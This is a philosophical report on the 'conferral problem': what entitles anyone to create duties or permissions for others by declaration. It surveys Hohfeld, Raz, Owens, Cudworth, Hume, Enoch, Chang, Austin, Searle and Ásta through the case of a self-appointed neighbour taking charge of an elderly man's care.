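# The Conferral Problem: What Entitles Anyone to Create Duties or Permissions for Others

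## How saying something can change what people owe each other

People can sometimes change what others must or may do by saying so. A patient who consents to surgery makes it permissible for a surgeon to cut her open. A court that appoints a guardian gives one person duties towards another and some say over that person's life. The same words from a passer-by would have neither effect. The conferral problem is the question of how such acts are possible and what entitles a particular person to perform them. To confer, in this sense, is to give someone a duty, permission, right or role by a declaration, or something close to one, that the speaker intends to have that result.

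Suppose an elderly man lives alone and is more or less managing. His daughter lives some distance away and visits when she can. The woman next door tells them both that she is now in charge of his care and that they must follow her arrangements. He is to have his main meal at noon, and his daughter is to visit only on Sundays and ring the neighbour first. The neighbour means well and her arrangements are sensible, but nobody appointed her, and neither the man nor his daughter has agreed to any of this.

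The neighbour's announcement changed some things in ordinary ways. The daughter now knows what the neighbour intends, and may feel relieved or furious. If she relies on the announcement and cancels the paid helper, the neighbour may well have a duty to turn up. But the neighbour also claimed that the man now has a duty to eat at noon and that his daughter has a duty to stay away on weekdays. Neither of them had these duties that morning, and the question is whether the announcement created them.

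### Rights, duties and powers

The everyday word "right" is too imprecise here. "She has no right to do that" might mean that the neighbour acts wrongly in making her announcement, or that the announcement has no effect. In two articles of 1913 and 1917, the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld sorted the legal uses of the word into four positions, each of which has a counterpart in another person. He was writing about law, but the scheme works just as well for morality.

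A claim-right is a right that another person act or refrain. A man's claim-right that his neighbour stay out of his house is the same fact as her duty to him to stay out. A permission, which Hohfeld called a "privilege", is the absence of a duty. When the man asks her in for tea, her duty to stay out lapses. Permission to do something does not by itself give her a claim that anyone make room for her to do it. If he tells her that she may use his kitchen, he has not undertaken to keep it free, and he does her no wrong by standing at the stove all morning.

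Powers and immunities concern changes to these positions. The man has a power over the neighbour's duty to keep out, since he can lift it by inviting her in and restore it by asking her to leave. If he made her his agent for paying bills, she would have a power too, to make payments and agreements in his name. A person exposed to someone else's power has what Hohfeld called a liability, which is not yet a duty. A citizen liable for jury service, for example, has no duty to sit until a court summons her. An immunity is the absence of a liability. On the ordinary view, the daughter has an immunity against the neighbour over visits, because the neighbour can plead or complain but cannot make a Tuesday visit wrong by deciding that it is.

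In these terms, the neighbour claims a power over two people, and they can answer that they have an immunity. Having a power is different from being permitted to use it. A landowner who has contracted not to sell to a certain buyer can still validly sell to him, but breaks the contract by doing so. Similarly, a guardian with real authority over the man's visitors might have promised the daughter to consult her, then changed the hours without doing so. The new hours would stand, but the guardian would have broken a promise. The neighbour is probably in the opposite position, since she is permitted to announce whatever she likes but her announcements don't change anyone's duties or permissions.

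### What makes a power a normative power

Hohfeld's idea of a power covers almost any voluntary act that changes someone's legal position. Murphy (2025), in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise, We'll Grant you All*, recounts an objection the legal philosopher Joseph Raz made in 1972, that people change their legal position by assaulting someone or moving house without exercising a legal power. If the neighbour knocks the man over on the garden path, she acquires a duty to help him up, but nobody has conferred that duty. Chang (2020), in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, makes the same point about reasons in general, which can arise without anyone exercising a normative power. A boulder that falls onto a path gives a traveller a reason to swerve, and a punch on the nose gives the puncher a reason to make amends. Speech can also create reasons in this way, since someone who shouts insults then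 has a reason to apologise, even though cursing is not a normative power.

Raz's remedy was to count an act as exercising a normative power only if its effect is recognised because it is desirable for people to be able to bring about that effect when they want to. Signing a will passes this test, but assault does not, because the law's purpose in attaching liability to assault is not to let people take on liabilities whenever they please. The phrase "normative power" seems to date from that same year, since Murphy found no use of it before an exchange between Raz and Neil MacCormick at the Aristotelian Society.

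The philosopher David Owens uses a definition that descends from Raz's. *What Is the Problem with Authority?* describes a power to change "the deontic situation by declaration", where "deontic" covers duties and permissions. On his account, the neighbour commands the daughter to stay away on Tuesdays by communicating her intention that the daughter have a duty to do so. She must also intend the duty to arise from this very communication, rather than from some separate reason, such as the man's need for rest. Chang calls this kind of willing "reflexive", but she does not think it always needs an audience, since someone alone on her deathbed can forgive an old enemy and so change her own reasons for how to regard him. Conferral does need an audience, because the neighbour can hardly bind the daughter by a thought she keeps to herself.

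According to Pruss (2022), in *Normative powers*, Raz held that speaking changes what people owe each other "normatively" and not "causally". Pruss suggests a way to understand this. The speaker uses an ordinary ability, performing a speech act, in a setting where having performed it is part of what the duty consists in. Having promised is then part of being bound, not an earlier event that produced the duty. This seems a fair description of what a declaration is supposed to do, but it leaves open why any setting should give words such a role.

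The definition helps distinguish what the neighbour said from other things she might have said. She might have threatened to stop doing his shopping unless the daughter kept away on weekdays. That would give the daughter a reason to comply, perhaps a decisive one, but it would do so by making the alternative worse. Owens gives the example of a robber who orders a bank cashier to hand over the money. The robber needs the cashier to be frightened, and feels no need to pretend that the cashier has a duty to pay him.

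Or suppose she is a retired nurse and advises the daughter that weekday visits tire the old man out. The daughter could even do wrong by ignoring this advice. A patient may have a duty to follow her doctor's advice, as Owens allows, because she owes it to her family to stay well, or because she promised her insurer that she would. The duty then comes from the family tie or the promise, not from the doctor's declaring it. Outside the army, the doctor also cannot order the patient to comply if she ignores the advice.

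A prediction is even further from changing what people owe each other. "He will be in hospital by spring if this goes on" may, if true, trigger a duty the daughter already had to look after her father, but the neighbour has only supplied information. "You will both end up doing as I say" is also a prediction. It might well come true, but that would only show that they gave in.

Requests are harder to classify. In Owens's example, Tom asks his friend James to help him move house, and James may then have a duty to help. If so, Tom's request gave James a reason, and their friendship and the importance of the move turned that reason into a duty. Tom did not create the duty by declaring it. If he had simply told James to help, James would have been puzzled and might have had grounds to refuse. So if the neighbour had said "please could you ring before you come", the daughter might now have a duty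 to ring, which "you must ring" failed to give her. Owens counts requests as normative powers in a broad sense and reserves "deontic power" for declarations that create duties in the way a command is meant to. From here on, this report uses "normative power" in the narrower sense, which is the one that matters for conferral.

### Consent, promise and command

All three of these acts change duties by declaration, but they burden different people. When the man consents to the neighbour's coming in, he frees her from a duty she owed him. He gives up some of his own protection and asks nothing of anyone. When the neighbour promises the daughter that she will look in every morning, she binds herself. The daughter gains a claim-right and the power to release the neighbour from the promise or hold her to it. When the neighbour orders the daughter to stay away on weekdays, the neighbour gives up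 nothing and the daughter acquires the duty. According to Owens (2016) in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, the speaker in both a promise and a command communicates an intention to bind someone by that very act, and the two differ in who is bound.

That difference suggests why command most needs justification. One theory of promising, which Owens finds in the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, treats a promise as disposing of some of one's own liberty, much like selling something one owns. Whatever the theory's other problems, on this theory a promisor disposes of something that is her own, whereas a commander disposes of someone else's liberty, and it is fair to ask what entitles her to do so. Consent and promises can also affect third parties. If the man lets the neighbour move in, his daughter will have to put up with meeting the neighbour in the hallway, but the daughter has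 no new duty to obey anyone and can still visit on Tuesdays.

Practical authority is the normative power to put other people under duties by directing them. Raz, whose work dominates the modern discussion of it, took its central difficulty to be obedience. In *The Problem of Authority*, he states the problem as how one could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another", and his solution relies on the authority's better judgement. He also wrote that the fundamental point about authority is that it moves a decision from one person to another. Owens thinks this blurs the issue, because decisions also move when people do as a friend asks or a doctor advises, and neither stings the way an order does.

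On Owens's view, a binding order shifts responsibility for the commanded act to the person who gave the order. If an officer orders a soldier to confiscate a car and the order is binding, the soldier can send the angry owner to the officer, who must now answer for the confiscation. The soldier must still answer for having checked that the order was within the officer's remit, for how roughly he carried it out, and for any atrocity. By contrast, someone who keeps a foolish promise cannot refer complaints to the person she made it to. Owens takes acting freely to consist in being answerable for what one does, so he concludes that even a binding order takes away some of a person's freedom, however trivial the command.

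On this account, the neighbour's claim seems very large. Suppose the daughter obeys, stays away on weekdays for a month, and her father feels abandoned. If the order was binding, she could tell him to complain to the neighbour instead. That sounds absurd, and most people would expect her to answer to him herself. Owens admits that his account is controversial. A critic can reply that blame depends on what a person knew and intended, and that no declaration can change those facts. The reply has force, but the case for treating commands as special does not depend on the transfer of responsibility. It requires only that a command puts a burden on a person who may have had no part in taking it on.

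### Three separate questions

"Conferral problem" is not an established label and does not seem to have been used in this sense before. The nearest term comes from Stein's *The Personhood Conferral Problem* (2024), which is about whether to grant machines the status of persons. Philosophers discuss the subject of this report under several headings, chiefly normative powers, practical authority and standing. Partly for that reason, they often answer different questions, and an answer to one can look like an answer to another.

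Owens assumes that declarations can create duties and notes that others dispute it. Murphy, who is among the doubters, accepts such powers where law, club rules or shared custom establish them, but denies that anyone has them by nature. Anyone who doubts that declarations can create duties at all has no need to ask what entitles the neighbour to create them. But a person can fully accept that courts and promises create duties and still think that the neighbour's declaration creates none.

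That second thought is about standing, meaning whatever entitles this particular speaker to confer. A court-appointed guardian could use the neighbour's exact words, so the difference between them cannot lie in the words. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in a passage that Murphy quotes, wrote that the words of a promise bind only when "appropriate persons on appropriate occasions" use them. Standing therefore depends largely on what counts as "appropriate". Inside an institution, the rules may settle this. A dean has the power to suspend students if the conduct rules give it to her, even if a committee would have done the job better. The neighbour has no such rules to rely on. Even where rules do give someone authority, it may not be legitimate, because people can obey an authority and the law can recognise it without its holder being morally entitled to it. Owens says that the definition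 of a command does not settle who has the authority to command, or when a particular order binds.

Even if the neighbour had standing of some kind, we would still need to ask how far it reached, and over whom. The man can decide who enters his house. If he handed that decision to the neighbour, she could tell the daughter to stay out on Tuesdays and the daughter would have a duty to do so, but the neighbour would gain no say over how the daughter spent the rest of the day. The duties people already have may also limit what others can require of them. Suppose the neighbour, with proper authority, orders the daughter to come this Sunday, but the daughter has already promised the day to her own child. Grotius held that no promise can bind a person to do what is in itself unlawful, because a promise draws its force from what is in the promisor's power. Owens leans towards the view that a person's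 other duties do not, as such, limit what a promise or a valid order can bind her to do. If he is right, the daughter could have two genuine duties and be unable to meet both, through no fault of her own.

Authority to direct people is also separate from the right to force them. In an example of Raz's that Owens takes up, a man's neighbours keep filling his garden with bonfire smoke. He has no authority to order them to stop, yet he may be within his rights to light bonfires of his own until they do. Someone can also have authority without the right to use force. A parent may be entitled to tell a child to stay at home without being entitled to hold the child there by force, and a carer with authority over an old man's bedtime may have no right to lock his door.

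## Whether a declaration can create a duty at all

Suppose the daughter answers that she has no duty to do as the neighbour says, and the neighbour replies, "Then I order you to obey my orders." This doesn't help, because if she already had a duty to obey, the new order would be superfluous, and if she had none, she could ignore it too. The seventeenth-century English philosopher Ralph Cudworth based an argument on this point, and many philosophers have taken it to prove that nobody can create duties merely by willing them.

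### Cudworth's argument

Cudworth was attacking voluntarism, the view that obligations come from commands or decisions. For the Calvinists the commands were God's, and for Hobbes they were a sovereign's. *Cudworth and Normative Explanations* (Schroeder 2005) reconstructs his argument. Voluntarists have to admit that not every command obliges, since nobody has a duty to fetch a stranger's slippers just because the stranger says so. Cudworth thought that the commands that do oblige could differ from the rest only in the commander's right to command, together with "an antecedent obligation to obedience in the subjects". That obligation cannot itself come from a command, because a command to obey would bind only people who already had a duty to obey. Cudworth wrote that everyone would find a law requiring people to obey the lawgiver "ridiculous and absurd". So there must be at least one duty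 before any command can oblige.

Cudworth accepted that commands can bind. Richard Price, who took up the argument in the eighteenth century, explained how someone with rightful authority can make a previously indifferent act obligatory. The command changes the circumstances so that the act falls under a duty the person already had. Price thought promises worked in the same way. In Schroeder's example, a man promises to meet Sally for lunch at Plato's Diner. On Price's view, even after promising, he has no duty to be at the diner as such. He has a duty to keep his promises, and going to the diner has become a way of keeping one.

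Schroeder thinks that the argument, as philosophers usually put it, depends on an ambiguity in "you ought to do what God commands". This could mean that if God commands something, you ought to do it. It would then be true even if God had never commanded anything and nobody had any duties. Or it could mean that you already ought to obey God. A voluntarist needs only the conditional claim to explain why God's commands oblige and a stranger's do not. Cudworth needs the standing duty of obedience, which does not follow from the conditional claim.

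According to Schroeder, the argument has convinced so many people because they assume that a conditional like this can be true only because of some standing duty behind it. Sometimes that is right. Suppose a poetry teacher tells a student, Rachel, to write every morning about whatever she is thinking about. One morning she wakes up thinking about feather pillows. She ought to write about them because she already had a duty to write about whatever was on her mind. Schroeder calls this pattern the Standard Model, in which a person ought to do one thing because it is a way of doing something else that she ought to do anyway. If every explanation of a duty had to follow this model, Cudworth would be right.

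But Cudworth's argument would then prove too much, because it would also refute anyone who traces all duties to a single source. Suppose someone holds that people ought to do things only because those things produce the most good. Cudworth could ask why they ought to do what produces the most good, and there would be no further duty to cite in reply. Outside ethics, too, few explanations fit the Standard Model. Schroeder's example is Marcus, who is north of Chicago because he is in Milwaukee. Anyone in Milwaukee is north of Chicago, whether or not there is some other place that Marcus is already north of. At the South Pole he would be north of nowhere, and it would still be true that if he went to Milwaukee he would be north of Chicago.

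This means commands could bind without a standing duty of obedience, but it does not prove that any do. The positions of two cities explain the conditional about Milwaukee, and anyone who thinks that a particular speaker's orders bind must also explain why they do. Cudworth's argument therefore still supports a more modest conclusion, which is a problem for the neighbour. Something must have been true of her before she spoke that let her words bind the daughter, and she could not make it true just by speaking.

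### Hume on promises, and Lewinsohn on everything else

In his *Treatise of Human Nature* of 1739, David Hume claimed that a promise would be unintelligible until people had set up a convention of promising, and that even an intelligible promise would carry no moral obligation without one. He argued for the first claim by saying that, without a convention, a promise could only be an attempt to will an obligation into existence. He thought this attempt would be absurd, since nobody can create an obligation by a single act of will, and he did not believe that people would naturally attempt something absurd.

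Elizabeth Anscombe, who defended the same claim in articles of 1969 and 1978, presented it as a puzzle about meaning. "I promise" is meant to be a sign by which the speaker takes on an obligation, but the obligation is just the one that giving the sign creates. People who did not yet use the sign could not work out its meaning by looking for the obligation, because the obligation would not exist until the sign had its meaning. She responded by looking at how people learn to use such words. Children learn to respond to "you have to" and "you can't" while playing games and being taught manners, well before they have the idea of a rule or a right that might justify what adults say.

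Owens sees nothing unintelligible here, because both parties to a promise have the concepts they need to make and understand it. Lewinsohn (2024), in *The ‘natural unintelligibility’ of normative powers*, thinks this reply misses the point, because people can have all the relevant concepts and still be unable, if they are rational, to act with the required intention. He tries to prove this, and not only for promises. If he is right, nobody can consent or command without a convention either.

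Lewinsohn tests the simple principle that anyone who does something in order to put herself under an obligation thereby acquires the obligation. Suppose a woman believes this and wants to kick a rock in order to bind herself, though no custom attaches any significance to kicking rocks. Lewinsohn first argues that a person can do one thing in order to bring about another only if she believes that the first might help bring about the second. However much she wants rain, she cannot raise her arm in order to make it rain tomorrow, because she knows that doing so won't affect the weather. So to kick the rock in order to bind herself, the woman must believe that her kick might help bring about her obligation.

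According to the principle, however, a kick alone does not affect anyone's obligations. The woman becomes obligated because she kicked the rock in order to acquire the obligation. Her kick could therefore contribute only by helping to make it the case that she kicked the rock for that purpose, and Lewinsohn argues that it cannot do this. When Professor Plum kills Mr Boddy with a dagger, he does not kill him with a dagger by killing him. "Killed Boddy with a dagger" is a more specific description of what Plum did, and the fact that he killed Boddy does not help explain his having used a dagger. Similarly, the fact that the woman kicked the rock does not help explain her having kicked it for that purpose. If she understands this, she cannot believe that the kick will help to bind her, so she cannot kick the rock in order to bind herself, and the principle never applies to her.

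Lewinsohn illustrates this with the story of an ascetic who worries that she may be wrong about what pleases God. She consoles herself with the thought that God is pleased by anything people do to please him. Even if she is right, it would be mad of her to start squeezing doorknobs to please him, because her only reason to think it would please him is that she would be doing it for that purpose.

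Raz and Owens hold that a promisor communicates an intention to bind herself, rather than merely having one. Lewinsohn thinks this makes no difference. A speaker can convey such an intention only if her hearer can suppose she thinks that speaking might bind her. Both know that it will bind her only if she speaks with the right intention, and merely uttering the words does not help bring it about that she utters them with that intention.

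Conventions solve the problem because they attach the effect to something else, such as a signature or a raised paddle at an auction. A bidder can raise her paddle in order to bid because raising it helps make it true that she has bid. She could even raise it to scratch her back, having decided that the scratch was worth the price of the painting, and end up owning the painting. As far as Lewinsohn knows, the many legal rules that seem to require a real intention to change someone's legal position depend instead on apparent intention, meaning what the other party has good reason to infer from the circumstances.

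Critics are most likely to question the step about what a person must believe in order to act for a purpose. Felix Koch, in a published reply, suggests that a person's motive is one of the circumstances in which she acts. The woman could then believe that kicking the rock in these circumstances, her own purpose included, might bind her. Lewinsohn answers that a condition this loose would have absurd results elsewhere. Someone who swallows the red pill in order to learn the truth would count as having swallowed a pill of any colour in order to learn the truth. Koch thinks other requirements on acting for a purpose might explain what is wrong with that example. The dispute remains open, and it would be rash to conclude from the exact wording of one condition that no powers exist without a convention.

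Laitinen also raises a more everyday objection to Hume in *Normative Powers, Agency, and Time*. He imagines two strangers who meet in a desert, beyond the reach of any institution. One offers to fetch water for both, the other accepts, and the first comes back with none. He seems to have broken his word even though there was no convention to break. Laitinen adds that people must have had some power to create institutions before there were any. Hume had an answer to that, since he thought conventions could develop without promises or declarations, as two men rowing a boat fall into a common stroke.

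The desert case is harder to dismiss, but it does not separate the promise from reliance on it, because the second stranger would have walked to the oasis himself if he had not relied on the offer. Murphy, in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise*, discusses a case of Neil MacCormick's in which reliance alone creates the duty. A man on a cliff lowers a rope to someone on the beach who is about to be caught by the tide, and who could have run to a path if he had not waited for the rope. The man on the cliff must not now let go, although he has promised nothing.

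To test whether a promise alone creates a duty, we need a case in which nobody has relied on it. Murphy supposes that two farmers, Kurt and Bert, agree one Sunday to swap a day's work. Kurt will help on Bert's farm on Monday morning, and Bert will help on Kurt's on Tuesday. That evening Kurt learns that his nephew is free on Tuesday after all, and he calls the deal off. Bert has lost nothing and could not have made other arrangements in the meantime. Murphy argues that, if we consider only the two men's interests, there is no reason to hold Kurt to the deal. Many readers will still feel that Kurt has wronged Bert. Murphy follows Hume in thinking that only the value of the general practice of promising could ground an obligation here. He accepts that this view conflicts with common sense, since it implies that Kurt only appears to owe his help to Bert.

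### The grocer and the price of milk

Hume's followers deny that anyone can create duties by declaration without a convention. David Enoch accepts that people do create reasons by declaration, but argues in *Giving Practical Reasons* (2011) that this is less mysterious than it seems. He distinguishes three things that people might mean by giving someone a reason.

Enoch distinguishes three ways of giving someone a reason. The first, epistemic reason-giving, is pointing out a reason the person already has, as when a retired nurse tells a daughter that weekday visits tire her father. The second is merely triggering a reason. If a grocer raises the price of milk, his customers have a reason to buy less of it. They already had reason to look after their money, and the new price makes that reason bear on how much milk they buy. The third, robust reason-giving, is what people seem to do when they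 make a request or give an order. The hearer seems to have a new reason just because the speaker has said so, even though the speaker has neither pointed out an existing reason nor changed anything like a price.

Enoch argues that robust reason-giving is a special kind of triggering. The speaker intends to give the hearer a reason, communicates this intention, and intends the reason to depend on the hearer's recognising it. The grocer needs no such intentions. Even if he raised the price to make one particular customer drink less milk, it would make no difference whether she realised this, because the milk would cost her more either way. But a speaker can have all these intentions and still fail. Whether she succeeds depends on whether the hearer already had a reason to do as this speaker asks or requires. In *Authority and Reason-Giving* (2014), Enoch extended the account to authority, which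 he treats as an ability to give people duties in this way.

This partly answers Cudworth. Enoch agrees with him that nobody's will creates a duty from nothing. A soldier under orders already has a conditional reason to do whatever the officer orders, and the order specifies the act. Price would have called this an antecedent duty to obey. Schroeder's distinction allows Enoch to treat it as a conditional that doesn't depend on a standing duty. On either account the order makes a difference, because before it the soldier had no duty to confiscate that particular car. Cudworth's argument therefore doesn't prove that commands create no duties at all.

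The account does not tell us whose orders have this effect. Even in the grocer's case, it matters who changes the price, since a passer-by who crossed it out and wrote in a higher one would give nobody a reason to buy less milk. Enoch also faces Lewinsohn's challenge, because he adopts Raz's description of a promise as communicating an intention to bind oneself by that very communication. He could meet the challenge by accepting that a convention has to supply the means of communication. But Lewinsohn thinks this would work only for a promisor who was mistaken about where her obligation came from. If she knew that the convention mattered only as a way of conveying her intention, she would be in the same position as the woman with the rock.

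### Powers that are good to have

If a law or a club rule gives someone the power to bind by her words, the rule makes her words binding, at least as far as the law or the club is concerned. Raz thought that there could be powers without any such rule. In 1972 he wrote that promises bind because "it is desirable to make it possible for people to bind themselves". We have seen him use desirability to separate exercises of a power from acts like moving house. Here he also uses it to explain how people can have a power that no social rule creates. He thinks it is enough that it is desirable for them to have it.

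Murphy finds the same step in Grotius, who thought that because people need some way to oblige themselves, keeping promises is part of natural law. Hume agreed that people have this need, but thought they had to develop a convention to meet it.

The view is attractive partly because it explains why a foolish promise can bind, since it can be good to have a power even if some uses of it are bad. Raz also allows for what he calls chained powers. A power to make laws, for example, might include a power to set up the institution of marriage, which in turn gives couples a power to marry. Chang explains that a chained power can exist even if it is bad to have, as long as having the original power, with everything that follows from it, is good overall.

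Owens bases his version on human interests. He thinks that people have an "authority interest", an interest in having the right to oblige others to do certain things, and that the power to promise serves it. Chang points out that not every interest gives people such a power. People may have an interest in getting ahead of their neighbours, but this does not give them special powers to frustrate their neighbours' plans. She reports that Owens counts only interests that are part of a good life.

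The obvious objection is that things do not exist just because it would be good if they did. Donald Regan made this objection in 1989. Raz replied that if people had a duty to give to charity, they would give, and since it is good that they give, it is right to conclude, other things being equal, that they have such a duty. Murphy answers that people give because they believe they have a duty, and they can believe this even if the duty does not exist. And even if the duty itself led them to give, the good results would not prove that they had it. Murphy thinks that Raz is reasoning like a legislator. Legislators who decide that a power would be useful can enact it, but nobody can enact morality.

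The best defence of Raz's step comes from work on rights. Thomas Nagel, developing an idea of Frances Kamm's, suggests that people have rights because it is better for them to be inviolable, meaning that others may not use them in certain ways even for good ends. He grants that one could not prove that there is an afterlife by showing that it would be better if there were one, but thinks that moral conclusions may be different. Daniele Bruno, whom Murphy also discusses, defended this kind of argument in 2022. Bruno observes that violating a person's autonomy can wrong her without otherwise making her worse off, and he holds that only the value of having the right can explain this.

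Murphy replies that we are convinced in these cases by a belief about the status people actually have. If inviolability improved the world just by existing, the world would be better still with inviolable cardboard boxes. This seems right, and it is a particular problem for powers of command. People's status as agents who run their own lives might explain why they control access to their own bodies, and perhaps why they can make promises, but it does not explain why one person could give orders to another.

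According to Murphy, Owens holds roughly that the value of a power can at least turn an existing conventional power into a moral one. Since the practice already exists, the argument doesn't depend on what would happen if people adopted it. But Murphy thinks that the value of a practice gives us reason to welcome and support it, and does not by itself turn its rules into moral duties. Owens avoids part of this objection because he holds that having an obligation does not entail having any reason to do what it requires. This makes obligations easier to create, but it leaves open whether the daughter has a reason to stay at home on Tuesday, which is what she wants to know.

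Chang allows that accounts like these might explain why a promise gives someone a reason, but she objects that they don't show how the reason is up to the promisor in any special way. On these accounts, a promisor triggers an existing principle by meeting its condition, just as someone who throws a punch triggers a principle that requires amends. Both choose whether to act, and the promisor also chooses what to promise, but a principle that neither of them made determines which reasons follow. Promising takes less effort than punching someone or having a child, but Chang thinks this freedom is too trivial to matter.

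Chang proposes that people have what she calls robust normative powers, in which an act of will itself makes something a reason. (Enoch uses "robust" differently, since he explains robust reason-giving by triggering.) She compares this to coining a word and giving it a meaning by stipulation. For example, a person who is ten pounds overweight already has a reason to cut down on sugar. If she commits herself to treating her weight as a reason, that commitment itself gives her a further one. Chang thinks that people can do this only where no common scale measures the reasons at stake, since such a scale would leave nothing for the will to settle.

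Raz could reply that he never claimed to explain this kind of freedom. As Chang acknowledges, he distinguishes normative powers by what justifies them, not by any special way in which they produce reasons. That is enough for conferral, because if a true principle gave effect to the neighbour's words, the daughter would have a duty to stay away on weekdays, even if the neighbour had merely triggered it. Chang's own proposal is less helpful here than it is for promises. She describes robust powers as a way of creating reasons for ourselves, and it is hard to see how the neighbour's commitment could be the source of a duty for the daughter, who has committed herself to nothing.

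### What this means for the neighbour

None of these views supports the neighbour's claim, but they differ on what she lacks. Cudworth would ask what duty the daughter already had that the neighbour's orders could fall under. The most plausible candidate is her duty to do what is good for her father. That duty might well require her to respect a sensible mealtime, but it would do so because the mealtime was sensible, and would do so equally if the neighbour had only advised it.

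For Hume and Lewinsohn, she lacks a convention that gives her words the significance she wants. If people on the street had long accepted that the nearest neighbour takes charge of anyone who lives alone, she could use her announcement to take up that role. Whether the custom gave the daughter a moral duty would be a further question, and Murphy would deny that the custom's usefulness was enough to settle it.

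Enoch can say that the neighbour has made an intelligible attempt to give the man and his daughter new duties. The attempt fails unless they already had reason to do what she in particular tells them, and nothing in the story suggests that they did.

On Raz's view, we have to ask whether it would be good for people in the neighbour's position to have this power, and it is hard to see how it could be. If anyone could take charge of an old man's care by announcing it, the neighbour on the other side could do the same an hour later, with dinner at six and a visit every day. Chang also worries that nobody can know in advance how people will use a power, so nobody can know whether it is good on the whole for them to have it. A power limited to guardians checked by a court is much easier to defend, but the neighbour is not one of them.

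Even then, it may not be clear what good the power to impose duties would do. Murphy raises this doubt about parents. Children may be better off if their parents are allowed to restrain them and make decisions for them, but he cannot see how a duty to obey does the children any further good. Similarly, the old man may need somebody to cook for him at noon without needing a duty to eat.

On Chang's view, the neighbour can do the most by herself. If she commits herself to the man's welfare, she may give herself new reasons to cook his lunch and look in on him in the evening. Her commitment would not change his duties or his daughter's.

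## Authority based on social recognition

If the daughter complained to the local council about the neighbour, an official would probably first ask who had put her in charge, not whether noon is a good time for lunch. His question fits the view that standing is a social fact. On this view, a person can confer duties and permissions only because the people around her treat her office or position as able to do so.

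This view explains why a judge who retires on Friday can no longer sentence anyone on Monday, even though she knows as much law as before. Only the position other people recognise her as holding has changed. It also explains why a Church of England priest can legally marry a couple, whereas in France only the ceremony at the town hall has legal effect. It would be odd to attribute this to some difference between English and French priests. The view extends Hume's and Lewinsohn's claim that declarations need conventions, since it holds that conventions settle who may use the words as well as what the words do. To explain authority, it relies only on people's ordinary habit of going along with one another.

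### What has to be in place before the words work

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin worked out much of this in his 1955 lectures, published in 1962 as *How to Do Things with Words*. He studied performatives, utterances such as "I name this ship" that do something rather than report something. Austin did not think of performatives as true or false, but they can go wrong, and he listed the conditions they must meet. There must be an accepted procedure with a conventional effect, and the people and circumstances must be the right ones for it. The participants must carry it out correctly and completely. If the procedure calls for certain thoughts or intentions, the participants must have them and act accordingly afterwards.

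Insincerity does not stop a performative from taking effect. Someone who promises with no intention of keeping her word has still promised. But if there is no accepted procedure for the act, or the wrong person uses it, the act misfires and has no effect. In one of Austin's examples, a man walks up to a ship, smashes the bottle against it and declares that he names it the *Mr. Stalin*. He has not named the ship, because nobody chose him to do so. The neighbour seems worse off, since she does not even have an accepted procedure to misuse.

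Austin's conditions specify when an act succeeds, but they don't explain how a procedure comes to affect what people owe each other. John Searle, who had studied with Austin, tried to explain this. In his view, people create institutional facts by treating one thing as another in a certain context, such as a piece of paper as money. In *Making the Social World* (2010), he argued that they do this through "status function declarations", which make something the case by representing it as being the case. A status function is a job that a person or thing can do only because people collectively recognise its status.

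VanKammen and Rea's *A Dilemma for Conferralism* retells one of Searle's examples. A wall around some buildings keeps people out until it crumbles and anyone could step over it. The locals may still treat the line of stones as something they ought not to cross. The stones are then a boundary only because people recognise them as one. Searle thinks a person can become a leader in much the same way, because others treat them as one. Leaders then have the rights and duties that go with that status. The people who recognise them need not approve of them, since someone can recognise the tax office and still hate everything it does.

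### Ásta's umpire

The Icelandic philosopher Ásta, who publishes under one name, has the most detailed theory along these lines. In *Categories We Live By* (2018), she asks five things about any status that people confer on one another: what the status is, who confers it, what they do to confer it, in which context they do so, and what underlying feature, or "base property", they are trying to track.

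Ásta's main example is the strike in baseball. During a game, the umpire confers the status of a strike on a pitch by judging and calling it. He is trying to track whether the ball passed through the strike zone, but according to Ásta, his perception that it did makes the pitch a strike, even if he is mistaken. People are often infuriated that officials' mistaken judgments still take effect. For example, a court that mistakes deafness for confusion can still give an old man a guardian, and he will have one until another court rules otherwise.

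Ásta distinguishes the formal authority of an umpire from an informal position that she calls "standing", a narrower sense of the word than the one used in this report. The popular pupils at a school may have standing to decide who is cool, although no rule appoints them. She says that if the people with standing disagree, they fail to give anyone a stable status. So if half the street deferred to the neighbour and the other half ignored her, we could say at most that her position was unsettled.

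Ásta's notion of conferral is also broader than we need, because it does not require an intention to confer. Pupils can make someone an outcast by never talking to her, even if none of them believes that she is one. Mašala, in *Conferrals as Social Acts*, objects that almost anything seems to count as an act of conferral for Ásta, including official documents, attitudes and even perceptions. He proposes treating conferrals as "social acts" in the sense of Adolf Reinach, a German philosopher of law who wrote in 1913 about acts, such as promising and commanding, that must reach the person addressed. That would bring her theory closer to cases like the neighbour's, in which someone openly tries to change what other people must do.

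Åsa Burman has objected that Ásta's theory cannot explain economic class. Whether a person owns a factory or has to work in one affects what she can do with her life, but it does not depend on how anyone perceives her. She may not even know her own class. Ásta replied that the theory does cover social class, which depends on such things as accent and table manners. She accepted that it does not fit economic class, which she compared to recessions, since these could have happened in ancient Babylon without anyone recognising them. She was undecided whether to call economic class a material category rather than a social one, or to limit her theory to statuses that depend on institutions and communities.

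This is a serious problem for a theory of oppression, which was Ásta's subject, but less serious for a theory of standing, which need not claim that every limit on what people can do is conferred. Burman's point is still useful here, because the neighbour has advantages that nobody gave her. She lives ten yards away and has her mornings free, whereas the daughter has a long drive. These facts may let the neighbour get her way for years without anyone recognising her as in charge.

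### Who authorised the authorities?

If an umpire can confer a social status because he has authority, and authority is itself a social status, then somebody must have conferred it on him. VanKammen and Rea ask who did. Suppose it was Major League Baseball. The league has authority over the game only because players, fans and umpires recognise it, and some of these people owe their own authority in baseball to the league. The first players could perhaps have conferred standing on one another all at once, but VanKammen and Rea think this is still circular, because each person's standing would depend on that of the others and nothing would explain how any of them came to have it.

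In law, the regress leads from each authority to a higher one. A judge can appoint a guardian because a statute gives judges that power. The statute is law because a legislature passed it, and a constitution gave the legislature the power to pass it. But somebody wrote the constitution, and if we ask what office entitled them to do so, we eventually reach people who held no such office.

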